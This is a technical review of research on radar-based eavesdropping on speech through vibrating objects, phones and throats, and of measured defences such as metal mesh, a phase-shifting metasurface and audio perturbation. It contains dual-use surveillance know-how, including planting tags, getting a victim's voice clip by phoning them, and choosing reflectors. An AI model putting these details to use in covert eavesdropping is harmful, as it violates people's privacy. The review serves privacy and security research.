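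Longer wavelengths can work without a planted device if the target moves enough. In 2015, Wei and colleagues used Wi-Fi signals to recover digits through drywall from a loudspeaker. A loudspeaker's surface moves far more than a bag or a sheet of paper across the room, so the same approach would have much more difficulty recovering speech from a light object near people talking.

RadEar avoids the problem by sensing the sound inside the room, so the radio signal only has to carry the result through the wall. It can therefore use a low frequency without measuring micrometre movements from outside, but the attacker needs access to the room beforehand. InjectEave avoids the problem by picking up audio already in a device's circuits.

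Prior access to the room doesn't by itself let an attack work through a heavy wall. mmPhone and mmSpeech both rely on a film placed in the room beforehand, but report tests only with light barriers. The film makes the sound easier to detect, but the wall absorbs the short-wavelength radio signal just as it would without the film. If an attacker can already place something in the room, RadEar's results are more worrying than those of mmPhone and mmSpeech.

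If an attacker can't enter the room, success depends mainly on what the weakest part of the room's boundary is made of. In describing mmEcho, Hu and colleagues explicitly assume that part of the boundary is soundproofing that mmWave signals can penetrate. Many meeting rooms meet that condition because they have a glass front or a wooden door. Concrete on the other three sides would then make little difference if the radar had a suitable reflector in view through the glass or the door.

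## How much training data does an attack need, and whose?

Some attacks need no training data. Most others train on thousands of recordings that an attacker can make from public speech before choosing a victim. Recordings of the victim are much harder to get. *VibSpeech* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that needs only two to four seconds of the victim's voice. Without that clip, the attack's output is slightly better than the raw vibration signal on one measure and worse on another.

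The most detailed comparison table does not show this difference. In their survey, Han and colleagues rate "training effort" as low for attacks that need no training, middle for fewer than 10 samples and high for more than 10. They define these levels in a table of attacks on typing, where the scale makes some sense because a keypad has only about ten keys. It works badly for speech. A sample lasts less than a second in mmSpy, which recognises digits and keywords in phone calls, and at least eight seconds in mmSpeech. Both attacks would be rated high, and so would one that needed only eleven words from the victim.

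VibSpeech doesn't fit the scale at all. Its single clip of the victim would put it in the middle level, but its neural networks also learned from hundreds of hours of public speech, which would put it in the top one. Sorting the data by source is more informative:

| System | Public speech | Attacker's own radar recordings | Speech from the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| mmEcho | None | None | None |
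| mmSpy | About 27,000 digits and 35,000 command words | About 5% as many | None |
| mmSpeech | 26,588 audiobook clips | About 1,900 clips | None |
| VibSpeech | Hundreds of hours | None | 2 to 4 seconds |

The table leaves out the speech recognisers that turn the recovered sound into text, which other people have already trained.

Fifteen of the survey's 18 eavesdropping systems need some training data. Of the three that don't, only mmEcho was tested on sentences.

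### Making radar data from public speech

mmSpy learns from labelled recordings, each marked with the word it contains. Basak and Gowda used two public collections, one with 30,000 recordings of digits spoken by 60 people and the other with 38,546 recordings of ten short commands, such as "stop" and "yes". No radar collection of that size existed, so they altered about 90% of the recordings to resemble noisy radar output and trained mmSpy on the result. They then adjusted it with a much smaller set of real radar recordings, which they made by playing some of the public speech on their own phones.

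For the digits, that smaller set is roughly 1,350 recordings, or less than 25 minutes of speech, and none of it has to come from the victim. Basak and Gowda assume that the attacker has a phone of the same make and model as the victim's, and they tested mmSpy on a different handset from the one used for the training recordings.

This approach becomes impractical for a large vocabulary. The digit collection has 3,000 recordings of each digit, and at that rate the 10,000-word vocabulary of *WirelessTap* would need 30 million. Systems that learn to repair sound avoid the problem because they can train on any sentence and don't need the words labelled.

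mmSpeech is one of these. Han and colleagues, who built it, first trained it on 26,588 public audiobook clips with artificial noise added. They then played 2,400 other clips, read by 47 people, through a loudspeaker and recorded the vibration of a film with radar. Each clip lasts at least eight seconds, so the radar recordings total more than five hours. For the main results, 80% of them went into training.

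The synthetic clips helped only slightly. Without them, the frequency-weighted signal-to-noise ratio fell from 9.43 to 9.13 decibels and STOI from 0.80 to 0.79. The paper's text gives the fall in STOI as 0.11, but its table shows 0.01. Han and colleagues conclude that the synthetic data "significantly enhance model performance", which seems too strong for differences this small. However, they made this comparison only on speakers whose voices were already in the real training data, and synthetic speech from many other people might help more with a stranger's voice.

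Other teams also combine a lot of synthetic data with a little real data. *mmWave-Whisper* did this for phone calls, and Xu, Chen and colleagues did it in *mmEar* to make their attack work on different headphones. Radar recordings are scarce, but an attacker can find plenty of public speech recordings and prepare them without going near the target.

### A few seconds of the victim's voice

VibSpeech uses two neural networks, both trained on public recordings, to fill in the frequencies that the radar misses. One turns the clip of the victim into a numerical description of their voice, and the other uses that description to predict the frequencies from about 500 Hz to 8 kHz.

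The VibSpeech paper gives the same scores as the mmSpeech paper for the attack with and without a clip of the victim. It also reports what happened when Wang and colleagues used the wrong person's voice:

| Signal and voice clip | Signal-to-noise ratio | MCD |
|---|---|---|
| Raw vibration signal | 0.2 dB | 11.5 |
| VibSpeech, victim's clip (average) | 5.4 dB | 3.9 |
| VibSpeech, random noise instead of a clip | −2.4 dB | 9.7 |
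| *Separate test on one man's speech* | | |
| VibSpeech, his own clip | 5.9 dB | 3.3 |
| VibSpeech, another man's clip | 0.1 dB | 9.1 |
| VibSpeech, a woman's clip | 0.2 dB | 10.2 |

The other man's voice was hardly more useful than the woman's, so knowing the victim's sex probably isn't enough. That conclusion rests on only three people, though, and a voice closer to the victim's might work better.

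The −2.4 decibels is a fair measure of how much VibSpeech depends on the clip, but the mmSpeech paper uses it as the score of a rival attack, which is less fair. Wang and colleagues designed the network to receive a description of the victim's voice and then gave it random noise, so it produced high frequencies that didn't match the speech. A version designed to work without a clip might have done better, although probably not as well as one that had the victim's voice.

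In a test of different clip lengths, two seconds were enough for a ratio above 6.1 decibels, and longer clips generally helped. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker might get a clip by calling the victim, and warn people about posting voice samples online.

Wang and colleagues tested VibSpeech with clips of the victim's voice that were probably better than a recording of an ordinary phone call. Each clip came from the same public collection as the sentences they were trying to recover, so it was a clean recording of the same reader, probably made with the same microphone. VibSpeech uses the clip to predict frequencies up to 8 kHz, but a traditional telephone line carries nothing above about 3.4 kHz. The results therefore don't show how well a clip from a phone call would work. They also scored the speech with MCD and signal-to-noise ratio rather than WER, so we don't know how many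 extra words the victim's clip makes recognisable.

Still, a few seconds of speech is much less than some earlier methods needed. A common approach is to train a network on vibration signals paired with clean recordings of the same speech. For private conversations, the attacker would need a good microphone recording of the victim, and someone who could place that microphone might not need a radar to eavesdrop.

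### New voices, rooms and devices

Wang and colleagues also trained a network on pairs from 20 people, then tested it on other recordings of the same people and on 20 strangers. The VibSpeech test used the same strangers, with a short clip of each. The mmSpeech team ran a similar comparison, in which they left seven of their 47 speakers out of the training data.

| System | Speakers in the training data | New speakers |
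|---|---|---|
| Network trained on pairs | 6.5 dB | Below 0.2 dB |
| VibSpeech, with a clip of each speaker | – | Above 5.3 dB |
| mmSpeech | 9.43 dB | 8.44 dB |

The network trained on pairs lost nearly all its benefit with new speakers, but mmSpeech lost only about 1 decibel. One likely reason is that mmSpeech's radar captured a wider range of frequencies, so its network had to fill in less of each voice. It may also have helped that mmSpeech's training data had more speakers, including those in the synthetic clips. No experiment has tested the two explanations separately.

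The small loss is good evidence that mmSpeech doesn't need to be trained on the target's voice. The loss slightly understates the effect of a new voice, because the new speakers' raw signals happened to be a little better. mmSpeech improved the raw signal by 6.98 decibels for familiar speakers and 5.86 for new ones. The gap between the best and worst speakers, about 3.55 decibels, was larger than the gap between familiar and new ones, so results for another seven people could differ noticeably.

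The seven speakers were new to mmSpeech, but the equipment was the same as in training. Han and colleagues describe a single arrangement for collecting the 2,400 clips, with the same model of loudspeaker and the film and radar at fixed distances. A real attacker would face a new voice, a new loudspeaker and a new room all at once. The vibration depends on the loudspeaker and the film as well as the voice, so a network can adapt to all three. The tests don't show how much of mmSpeech's performance depends on adapting to the equipment.

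mmSpy has the opposite gap in its tests. Basak and Gowda tested it on a new handset, but their training data included all the speakers. The comparison tables in the VibSpeech and mmSpeech papers say that mmSpy needs a "light" amount of data from its target or victim, whereas Basak and Gowda say that the attacker needs no training data from the victim's phone. Both descriptions miss part of the picture. mmSpy doesn't require a recording from the victim, but its published accuracy is for voices that it had already learned from. The voice in a phone call belongs to the remote caller, whom the attacker may know nothing about.

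VibSpeech comes closer to a test under entirely new conditions. Wang and colleagues trained its networks without any radar recordings, so the networks could not have adapted to the test room or equipment. They tested it on four external loudspeakers, two laptops, two thin materials and a person speaking live. MCD ranged from 3.5 to 7.3 and was worst for the live speech. VibSpeech can therefore work with unfamiliar equipment, but the quality is noticeably lower and it still needs the clip of the victim.

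### Does an attack need training at all?

Hu and colleagues argue that an attack doesn't need training data. They point out that machine learning needs large labelled data sets, and that the victim's data is usually hard or impossible to obtain. Their attack, mmEcho, uses only signal processing, so it can't overfit to a particular voice. They did choose some of its settings by comparing mel-cepstral distortion and word error rate on test recordings, but that is a much milder form of fitting than training a network.

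mmEcho reports better results than two trained systems. Its accuracy on spoken digits was 86.27%, against 61.89% for mmSpy. Through glass, its mel-cepstral distortion (MCD, where lower is better) was 2.77, against 3.71 for MILLIEAR.

Hu and colleagues took the mmSpy figures from mmSpy's own paper instead of running mmSpy again. They used the same collection of digits and pointed their radar at the back of a phone, as Basak and Gowda had, but small differences in volume, phone position or radar settings could explain part of the gap. They seem unlikely to explain all of it, since mmEcho performed clearly better at every distance.

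But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. mmEcho recovered the sound without training, but Google's speech recogniser identified the digits, and Google had trained it on far more speech than Basak and Gowda used for mmSpy. mmEcho also kept higher frequencies than mmSpy, which discarded everything above 2 kHz. An attacker can therefore do well without collecting training data, but the result doesn't show that training is useless.

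mmEcho had a lower MCD than MILLIEAR for all four voices compared, which were those of Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Bill Gates and Anne Hathaway. Hu and colleagues don't say whether they reran MILLIEAR or reused its earlier scores. Hours of clean speech from these four people are available online, so an attacker could easily collect enough to train MILLIEAR. That would be much harder for a manager whose voice isn't public.

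Signal processing may not always be enough. In the VibSpeech paper, Wang and colleagues argue that existing mmWave attacks need either an ideal reflector, which responds over a wide range of frequencies, or a lot of training data from the target. They measured how tinfoil, a chip bag and a loudspeaker vibrated, using a laser sensitive to movements of less than a nanometre. The vibration was 26 to 33 decibels weaker at 1 kHz than at its strongest, and 31 to 41 decibels weaker at 2 kHz.

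Unprocessed audio from the laser had an MCD of 9.7, compared with an average of 3.36 for mmEcho. VibSpeech, using a clip of each speaker, reduced the MCD of the laser's audio to 4.3. This suggests that a more precise sensor wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because the surface hardly moves at the missing frequencies.

mmEcho's results are hard to reconcile with this. Hu and colleagues also used tinfoil and a chip bag, yet they report a close match to the original speech up to about 3.5 kHz. Part of the difference may be that mmEcho's score is for processed audio and the laser's is for raw audio. The loudspeakers, volumes and methods of calculating MCD could also matter. Until someone runs both systems on the same recordings, it isn't clear how often an attacker could do without training.

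mmEcho's own tests show that its results depend on the reflector. With nine everyday materials, average WER ranged from 10.60% to about 36.5%. A trained network could try to fill in what a poor reflector loses, at the risk of filling it in wrongly, but mmEcho has nothing to fill it in with.

Some attacks use machine learning without clean recordings of the victims. In *Who Speaks What from Afar*, Wang and colleagues use only the radar signals from a meeting and separate the speakers by position rather than by known voices. RadEar, which uses a planted tag, also learns without clean reference audio. Both avoid one of the least realistic assumptions in earlier work, that an attacker can get good recordings of people in a private meeting.

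Training without labels lowers accuracy. In digit tests with 40 speakers, Shi and colleagues report accuracy of 88 to 98% with labelled training speech and 64 to 86% without it, which is still far better than guessing.

### Using public speech recognisers

Little of what a speech recogniser has to learn is specific to radar, so an attacker can now get most of it from a public model that is already trained. OpenAI trained the first version of Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio, while mmSpeech's radar recordings add up to a few hours.

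The more closely the recovered sound resembles ordinary speech, the less work it takes to transcribe. mmEcho fed its audio directly into Google's recogniser, whereas mmSpeech needed a recogniser tuned to its audio. The tuning used recordings taken from the roughly 1,900 clips that had already trained mmSpeech, so the attacker wouldn't have to collect more.

*mmWave-Whisper* transcribed fewer than half the words correctly, even with Whisper's earlier training. A public model can reduce the data an attacker needs, but it can't reliably recover sounds that the radar didn't capture.

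Attacks may become more effective as public speech recognisers improve. An attacker who saved a radar recording could run it through a better recogniser a year later, with no new access to the room. None of these studies measures how much that would help.

EchoLLM, Yao and colleagues' attack on bone-conduction headphones, goes further by using the wearer's own speech as context to help recognise what the headphones are playing. If the wearer says "Friday is fine, but not before ten", for example, the other person has probably just suggested a meeting, so the recogniser can favour words about days and times over others that sound similar.

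EchoLLM reports a WER "as low as 5.23%". This is a best result, so it shouldn't be ranked against averages such as mmEcho's 18.10%. It is also lower than the 7.24% that the recogniser in the mmSpeech study scored on the original audiobook recordings, without radar. Context, easier sentences or a better recogniser could all lower the error rate, so the comparison doesn't show that EchoLLM's radar audio was clearer than those recordings.

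VibSpeech's clip can be any few seconds of the victim's voice, even from a recording made months earlier, whereas EchoLLM's context helps most when it comes from the conversation under attack. To get that context, the attacker presumably has to hear what the wearer is saying at the time, which would already give them half of the conversation.

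## Would the attacks work on a real conversation?

Radar can recognise single words people say aloud, at least when they sit still and choose from a short list. Following a conversation is much harder. Many of the best results for whole sentences come from loudspeakers playing recordings, while most tests with people talking used digits or other single words.

| System | Source in the main tests | Live speakers | Words recognised in live speech |
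|---|---|---|---|
| Wavesdropper | People | 23 | 91.3%, from a list of 57 words |
| Shi and colleagues | Loudspeaker | 10 | 87.2% of digits, or 49.8% without labelled speech from the victim |
| *Who Speaks What from Afar* | Loudspeaker | 3 | Not measured |
| mmEcho | Loudspeaker | None | – |
| mmSpeech | Loudspeaker | None | – |

VibSpeech's researchers also ran one live test, which gave their worst MCD, but they didn't count how many words were right.

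### Replacing the loudspeaker with a person

If the reflector is an object in the room, such as a paper bag, a loudspeaker is a reasonable stand-in for a talker because the object vibrates in response to sound from any source. But a loudspeaker stays still and plays a clean recording at a steady volume, whereas people turn their heads and let their voices drop at the end of a sentence.

Shi and colleagues tested digits both ways, with a sheet of tinfoil as the reflector:

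| Training | Loudspeaker | People |
|---|---|---|
| With labelled speech from the victim | 93.2% | 87.2% |
| Without labelled speech from the victim | 77.3% | 49.8% |

In the second row, the software was trained on labelled recordings of other people, then adapted to the victim using unlabelled radar data from the attack.

Accuracy above 90% therefore required training on a lot of the victim's own speech. In the playback tests, the training data included about 30 recordings of the victim saying each digit. Shi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get this data by replaying speech from online videos near similar objects. That might work for someone with hours of talks online, but not for most people.

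They partly attribute the lower accuracy on live speech to quieter voices and less training data. Training data probably doesn't explain all of it. Accuracy without the victim's labelled speech was still 69.8% in a different test, which also used ten speakers and tinfoil but had a loudspeaker and a wooden wall in the way. Something about live speech seems to have made the task harder, even though the people sat closer to the tinfoil than the loudspeaker had been.

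If errors are independent, an attack with 87.2% accuracy per digit would get a spoken four-digit code entirely right about 58% of the time. At 49.8% accuracy, this falls to about 6%.

The live speakers were only 0.2 metres from the tinfoil. If they had been 1 metre away, the sound pressure on the foil would have been about a fifth as high. The radar was also close, at half a metre.

The system's listed range of 11 metres also comes from playback, not from a test of word recognition. Shi and colleagues report digit accuracy only up to 5 metres. Beyond that, they measured only how far the speech stood out from the noise. At 11 metres, speech from the tinfoil, cardboard box and paper bag was still above the level they treat as audible, but speech from a plastic bin was below it. These tests had no wall. In the test through a wooden wall, the radar was about 0.6 metres from the tinfoil, so the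 *RadEar* table's entry of 11 metres through a barrier combines two separate results.

### Measuring the throat

A radar that measures throat vibrations has to be tested on people. WaveEar is one such radar, but it was designed as a voice interface for users who want the device to hear them, and it needed the speaker to stay still within 2 metres. It is therefore weak evidence that a radar could eavesdrop on people who don't know it is there.

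In Wavesdropper's main test, 23 people sat 2.5 metres from the radar, behind soundproof double glazing, and said each of 57 words ten times. The system identified 91.3% of the words correctly. This suggests that Hu and colleagues are too pessimistic when they argue that the human body makes a poor target because it reflects a negligible amount of the signal.

The 23 speakers had also provided the training data, each recording every word 35 times. Wavesdropper suggests that an attacker could collect this data by aiming a radar at the victim somewhere unprotected, such as a café. The victim would have to say words such as "Thursday" and "nuclear" dozens of times each within range, and the attacker would need to know which word each recording contained.

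The 57-word list is an even bigger limitation. In the sentence "They will close the Leeds office on Friday the ninth", only "the", "on" and "Friday" are on the list. Wavesdropper would turn "Leeds" and "office" into words from its list. Its 91.3% accuracy applies to speech made up entirely of listed words, so it doesn't show how often the system would falsely detect "password" or "million" in ordinary talk.

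Wang and colleagues also tested several conditions that come closer to real life, using between two and five of the same speakers:

| Condition | Words recognised |
|---|---|
| Waving hands slowly while speaking | 84 to 96%, depending on the person |
| Loud music in the room | About 93% |
| Throat turned up to 30 degrees from the radar | Above 86% |
| Speaking at 2.9 words a second | 78%, or about 90% with improved software |
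| Two people talking at once, more than 0.5 m apart | Above 85% |
| Two people talking at once, 0.5 m apart | 23% |

Measuring the throat helps when loud music is playing, because the throat vibrates with the speaker's own voice and hardly at all with sound from elsewhere. A single radar can also measure two people separately as they talk at once, if their throats are far enough apart.

Speaking speed could be a bigger problem than it appears from the table. The fast speech was 2.9 words a second, or 174 words a minute, which isn't unusual in conversation. Wavesdropper first has to split speech into separate words, and at this speed it sometimes treated two words, such as "is zero", as one. The improved software corrected many of these errors, but words run together more in natural speech than in a list read aloud.

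A listener's movements can also interfere. When two people sat face to face and the listener rocked from side to side, the software recognised 11 of 136 affected words without a step that removes this interference, and 129 with it. Wang and colleagues expect sudden movements by the speaker, such as turning the head or standing up, to be harder to correct for because they can create noise at the same frequencies as the voice.

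### How loud is normal speech?

Researchers disagree about how loud a normal conversation is. Hu and colleagues put it at about 65 decibels and Wang and colleagues at 60 to 70, while Shi and colleagues call 70 common. A review of earlier attacks by Walker and Saxena (2021), in *SoK*, gives 40 to 60. (The title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of review paper.)

These differences are large. A sound of 75 decibels moves a reflector about ten times as far as one of 55.

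mmSpeech's main tests used speech played at 75 decibels. Han and colleagues found no significant loss of quality at 65 decibels but a clear one at 55, where MCD rose from 6.60 to 8.83. The room itself was fairly quiet, at 45 decibels. They don't give a WER for each volume.

mmEcho, whose average WER was still below 30% at 65 decibels, gives better evidence for ordinary volumes. That was the quietest level its researchers tried. It may be quieter than many people speak on a conference call, but people discussing something confidential often lower their voices.

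A decibel figure also depends on how far from the loudspeaker it was measured. Shi and colleagues measured 70 decibels at 0.3 metres. In open air this would be about 60 decibels at 1 metre, close to a normal speaking voice, so their playback volume was more realistic than it first appears.

Where the volume was measured may also explain why two results seem to conflict. With the volume at 65 decibels, Shi and colleagues found that speech recovered from tinfoil stayed above the level they counted as audible only when the loudspeaker was within 0.6 metres of it. In mmEcho, Hu and colleagues placed the loudspeaker 1 metre from the tinfoil at the same nominal volume, yet Google's recogniser got most of the words right. If they measured the volume at the tinfoil, their loudspeaker was about 10 decibels louder than the one in Shi's study. Differences in the radar processing could also have contributed.

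### Several people round a table

In a meeting, an eavesdropper also needs to know who said what. In *Who Speaks What from Afar*, Wang and colleagues worked this out by comparing the vibrations of several objects. Speech from each seat produces its own pattern across the objects, and software can group bits of speech with similar patterns.

Most of their tests used a loudspeaker that they moved between five positions. In a live test, three people sat at a table with three sheets of tinfoil on it and said each digit 20 times. The system assigned 99% of the recordings to the right person, for every pair of people and for all three together.

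That is a strong result for separating speakers, but it doesn't show that an eavesdropper could understand them. Wang and colleagues report 85% accuracy on digits in a loudspeaker test. They trained a separate network to recognise the digits, which required labelled examples, although separating the speakers didn't. For live speech, they report how far the voices stood out from the noise but not how many digits were recognisable.

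The researchers report that even slight changes in position alter the pattern, so someone who got up to use a whiteboard might count as a new speaker. The attack also assumes that people take turns, but in real meetings they interrupt each other, and laugh or agree while someone else is talking.

Hu and colleagues tested mmEcho on something closer to a dialogue. Two loudspeakers half a metre apart played a short synthetic conversation of greetings and brief replies, and the radar picked up both sides from one chip bag. They showed this by comparing sound spectra and did not report a word error rate. They tested overlapping sound with two sweeping tones, which are much easier to tell apart than two voices.

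### Walker and Saxena's objection

Walker and Saxena argue that researchers tend to test vibration attacks under conditions that help the attacker, which makes the threat look greater than it is. They reviewed ten studies that recovered sound with phone motion sensors, lasers, cameras and other devices. None used radio, and eight played their test sounds through a loudspeaker.

Some of the other test conditions also favoured the attacker. One study put the loudspeaker on the same surface as the phone sensing it, so vibrations could travel through the furniture. Another placed the sound source 1 centimetre from the light bulb that served as the reflector. A study with a high-speed camera used sound of 80 to 110 decibels. Of the two studies with live human speech, one used speech at 85 decibels, and the other used sensors that touched the speaker's nose.

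Walker and Saxena scored each study by the share of its test conditions that favoured the attacker, and added some laser measurements of their own. They concluded that none of the attacks was likely to recover live speech in a real situation. Their score helps judge how plausible an attack is, but it can't show that the attack would fail. Hu and colleagues cite the review as demonstrating that such attacks can't work on live speech, which is a stronger claim than the review makes.

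Part of the objection doesn't apply to later radar studies. They measure surfaces from a distance, so the sensor doesn't have to be on the same table as the loudspeaker. Wavesdropper and the system by Shi and colleagues both recognised words spoken live at fairly ordinary volumes. mmEcho transcribed sentences when the sound source was several metres from the reflector.

But these improvements come from different experiments. mmEcho cites the objection to earlier work, but its own sentences came from a loudspeaker, not live speech. Shi and colleagues used live speech, but from people well within the half a metre that Walker and Saxena class as "very close". Wavesdropper needed a large set of recordings from each victim. The missing test would count how many words researchers can recover when people talk freely, at normal volume and a metre or more from an ordinary object.

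The objection still seems right for open conversation picked up from objects in a room. It is less convincing for digits and keywords, where radar has worked on live speech.

### What an attack still depends on

Attacks that use room objects need a suitable reflector near the talker and in the radar's view. Both live tests of this kind used tinfoil, which is rarely found on a meeting table. In playback tests with the victim's labelled speech, Shi and colleagues got more than 93% of digits right with a cardboard box, a paper bag or a plastic bin, but only 64.5% with a printer. From 5 metres away, the radar detected no speech pattern on the printer. They conclude that their attack works when the object is within about a metre of the sound source.

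The reflector also has to stay still. A talker who paces is less of a problem, judging by mmEcho's results with a moving loudspeaker. Hu and colleagues left moving reflectors for future work, but they expect the effect to be small because the radar takes readings so quickly. Someone picking up the bag or pushing it aside would be a harder test than steady movement, though.

Music, traffic or an air conditioner shakes a paper bag just as a voice does, and the radar measures the combined movement. Background noise doesn't affect a throat this way, so Wavesdropper's good result with loud music doesn't carry over to mmEcho or to the system by Shi and colleagues.

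Some attacks also need access to the room, to place a film (mmSpeech) or a tag (RadEar). Shi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could instead take over a mmWave router or sensor already there, but they used a radar development board in their experiments, so they haven't shown that a hacked household device could do the same.

### Use outside the laboratory

The Great Seal bug shows that at least one government has used a planted radio device to listen to private speech. The mmWave results, by contrast, come from experiments in which the researchers chose the room, the reflector and the words, and the speech came from recordings or from volunteers who knew about the test. Such experiments can show that an attack is possible, but not whether anyone has used it.

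Public claims about similar techniques also call for caution. Walker and Saxena point to online tutorials for home-made laser microphones whose creators claim, without enough evidence, that the devices can pick up speech from across a street. They also found that news articles often made academic attacks sound more threatening than the experiments justified.

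## Which defences have been measured?

At least three defences have been tested against radar eavesdropping on speech. Hu and colleagues covered a wall with metal mesh. Shaikhanov, Al-Madi and colleagues (2025), in *Spoofing Eavesdroppers with Audio Misinformation*, put a thin electronic sheet in front of a phone. Chang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *EveGuard*, used software to alter audio slightly before a loudspeaker plays it. All three worked in the tests, but only EveGuard was tested against an attacker who could adapt, and only the mesh could protect a person speaking aloud.

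| Defence | Radar measured | Distance to the radar | Without defence | With defence | Attacker could adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal mesh | Chip bag near a loudspeaker | About 1 m | MCD 3.26 | MCD 11.39 | No |
| MiSINFO (sheet on a phone) | Phone earpiece | 0.5 m | Every word recognised | No words recognised | No |
| EveGuard (software) | Tinfoil near a loudspeaker | 0.5 to 2.5 m | WER 8.5% | WER 68.2% | Yes |

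### Why soundproofing and encryption don't help

Soundproofing keeps sound from leaving a room, but the radar measures an object inside the room, where the voice is just as loud. The defence therefore depends on how well the barrier blocks radio waves, and a good sound absorber may barely block them, as the mmEcho tests with cotton and polyester showed. Soundproofing is still useful against microphones and people listening at the door.

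Encryption protects a call while it travels between two phones. The receiving phone decrypts the call to play it, and its earpiece then vibrates with the ordinary sound, so an encrypted calling app does not protect against a radar aimed at the phone. According to the University of Maryland's *Shaikhanov Paper to be Presented at IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy*, a news item from May 2025, attackers can get round encryption this way without malware or "requiring physical proximity". In the experiments it describes, though, the radar was only half a metre from the phone.

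### A metal mesh on the wall

Metal reflects radio waves, so a room completely enclosed in metal would keep the radar's signal out. Hu and colleagues call this ideal but unrealistic. They tested a more practical version, a stainless steel mesh on a drywall barrier. In the test, a loudspeaker played speech a metre from a chip bag, which served as the reflector.

The mesh cut the radar's signal-to-noise ratio from 28.78 to 19.46 decibels, which reduces the power ratio to about an eighth of its original value. None of the barriers, distances or angles in the other tests caused as large a drop. Mel-cepstral distortion (MCD), which is higher when the recovered speech is less like the original, rose from 3.26 to 11.39.

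Hu and colleagues treat an MCD of 11.39 as too distorted for speech recognisers, but they give no WER with the mesh in place, and the MCD alone doesn't prove that the words were unrecoverable. In the *EveGuard* study, Chang and colleagues added random noise to speech and recovered it with a phone's accelerometer. The MCD was 10.4, yet their recogniser got only 24.4% of the words wrong. They had trained that recogniser for the task, so a standard one would probably have done worse, and a mesh may damage speech differently from noise.

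In a single test, a mesh greatly weakened one system's attack through one wall. It might not work as well when the radar measures a loudspeaker directly, because a loudspeaker vibrates much more than a chip bag.

A finer mesh would probably also block more of the signal. The openings in this one were 5 millimetres wide, slightly more than the wavelength of a 77 GHz radar, and shielding usually works best when the openings are much smaller than the wavelength. Hu and colleagues report results for only one mesh size.

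The test also doesn't cover attacks at lower frequencies, such as RadEar, the planted tag that Wang and colleagues tested through concrete. A 5-millimetre mesh should in theory block these much longer waves well, but it would have to enclose the whole room rather than cover only a glass front or a thin partition. That would probably cut off mobile phones too.

### A sheet that changes the echo

Shaikhanov and colleagues' system, MiSINFO, protects the phone instead of the room. It uses a metasurface, a thin sheet covered with metal elements smaller than the radio wavelength. Changing the voltage on the sheet changes the phase of a radio wave that passes through it. The radar's signal passes through the sheet and also reflects off the vibrating phone, so the radar receives a mixture:

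measured phase = phase from the phone's vibration + phase added by the sheet + noise

The defence works because the sheet can change the phase more than the phone's vibration does. The prototype varied the phase over a range of about 6 degrees, which would register as a movement of about 34 micrometres on a 77 GHz radar. That is nearly five times the 7 micrometres that Basak and Gowda give for a phone's earpiece.

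In the main tests, a phone played a 12-second message containing a name, a bank account number and a social security number. Amazon's speech recogniser got every word right from the radar signal when the sheet was switched off, but recognised nothing when the sheet had random voltages on it.

In another test, while the phone played one message, the researchers made the sheet imitate the vibration of a similar message with a false name and false numbers. The recogniser returned the false message, and the researchers report that it detected none of the original words. But the two messages share phrases such as "my bank account is", so only the name and numbers could show which message the recogniser had detected. The test with random voltages is clearer evidence that the sheet hides speech, although it also used just one short message.

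The paper's headline WER of 2.29% measures how accurately the eavesdropper received false speech, in a test with 1,006 words of the Declaration of Independence. A low figure is therefore good for the defender, but it doesn't show how much of a real call leaked.

All the tests used a stationary phone half a metre from the radar, and none included an attacker who adapted to the defence. The conference's reviewers said the short distance and stationary phone raised doubts about whether the extra cost and complexity were justified.

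The sheet may also work beyond this short distance. The phone and the sheet both change the phase of the same wave, so the sheet's change should still be larger when the radar is further away. The reviewers also thought this advantage would probably last. It is less clear how well the sheet would work on a phone that someone is holding and moving, which the researchers leave for future work.

The sheet uses at most a few milliwatts, and a user could switch it on only for sensitive calls. However, the prototype gets its voltages from a separate signal generator, so people can't yet use it on their own phones.

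### Altering the sound before it is played

EveGuard relies on people hearing speech across a wider range of frequencies than a radar can usefully measure from vibration. Chang and colleagues found that their radar picked up almost nothing useful above 2 kHz, so changes at low frequencies can spoil its recording while the speech still sounds natural. EveGuard first filters the speech to shift its balance of frequencies slightly, then adds sound below 500 Hz that is quiet enough for the speech to mask it.

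Chang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict what a vibration sensor would pick up from any piece of audio. They then used these predictions to train a second network to find changes to the audio that listeners would not notice but that would cause errors in speech recognisers.

They compared EveGuard with two other ways of altering the audio, each at the same strength:

| Audio played | MCD | WER | Digits recognised |
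|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.3 | 8.5% | 98% |
| With random noise | 7.7 | 12.8% | 94% |
| With changes designed to fool ordinary speech recognisers | 7.4 | 15.5% | 78% |
| With EveGuard | 13.4 | 68.2% | 3% |

These results are for an attack that used machine learning to improve the radar's recording. Against a signal-processing attack in the style of mmEcho, EveGuard raised WER from 9.2% to 70.1%.

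The tests favoured the attacker, who had training recordings made in the victim's room with the same equipment. Chang and colleagues trained EveGuard in a different room and on different speech. EveGuard worked at every distance they tried, from 0.5 to 2.5 metres. Some attacks have a longer range, but short distances are a harder test for a defence because the radar's signal is stronger. Even with the loudspeaker at 85 decibels, WER was 66.8%.

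EveGuard also raised the word error rate for other vibration sensors, from 12.2% to 73.2% for an optical sensor and from 15.4% to 88.6% for a phone's accelerometer.

Chang and colleagues also tested EveGuard against an attacker who adapted to it. The attacker knew how EveGuard works, but not its exact model, and had up to 30 minutes of matching recordings with and without the protection. At best, the attacker achieved a WER of 61.5% and recognised 9% of digits, about as many as guessing would. EveGuard is the only one of the three defences with evidence that it can withstand an informed attacker.

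Speech may still be unsafe at a WER of 68%. If about a third of the words come through, they could include a name or a date.

The listening test is more reassuring. Twenty-four volunteers heard speech that the attack had recovered from protected audio. Chang and colleagues report that 94.8% of participants could make out nothing and the rest vaguely heard only a few words. Since 94.8% of 24 is not a whole number, the figure must be a share of answers rather than of people, but the result is still strong.

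The volunteers found the protected audio itself almost as natural as the original, rating them 4.59 and 4.69 on a scale from 1 to 5. The software handles speech in 50-millisecond pieces, and each piece took less than 12 milliseconds to process on a modest desktop computer. The total delay of about 60 milliseconds is well below the 150 milliseconds that Chang and colleagues give as the limit for a good internet call, although the network adds its own delay.

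The reported radar tests of EveGuard measured objects near a loudspeaker. They don't show how well it would protect a call played through a phone's earpiece, the case MiSINFO was built for.

### Jamming and other proposals

Jamming would drown out the radar's echo with another radio signal. Hu and colleagues suggest using a second radar for this, and *mmWave-Whisper* lists jamming as a possible defence, but neither paper reports testing it.

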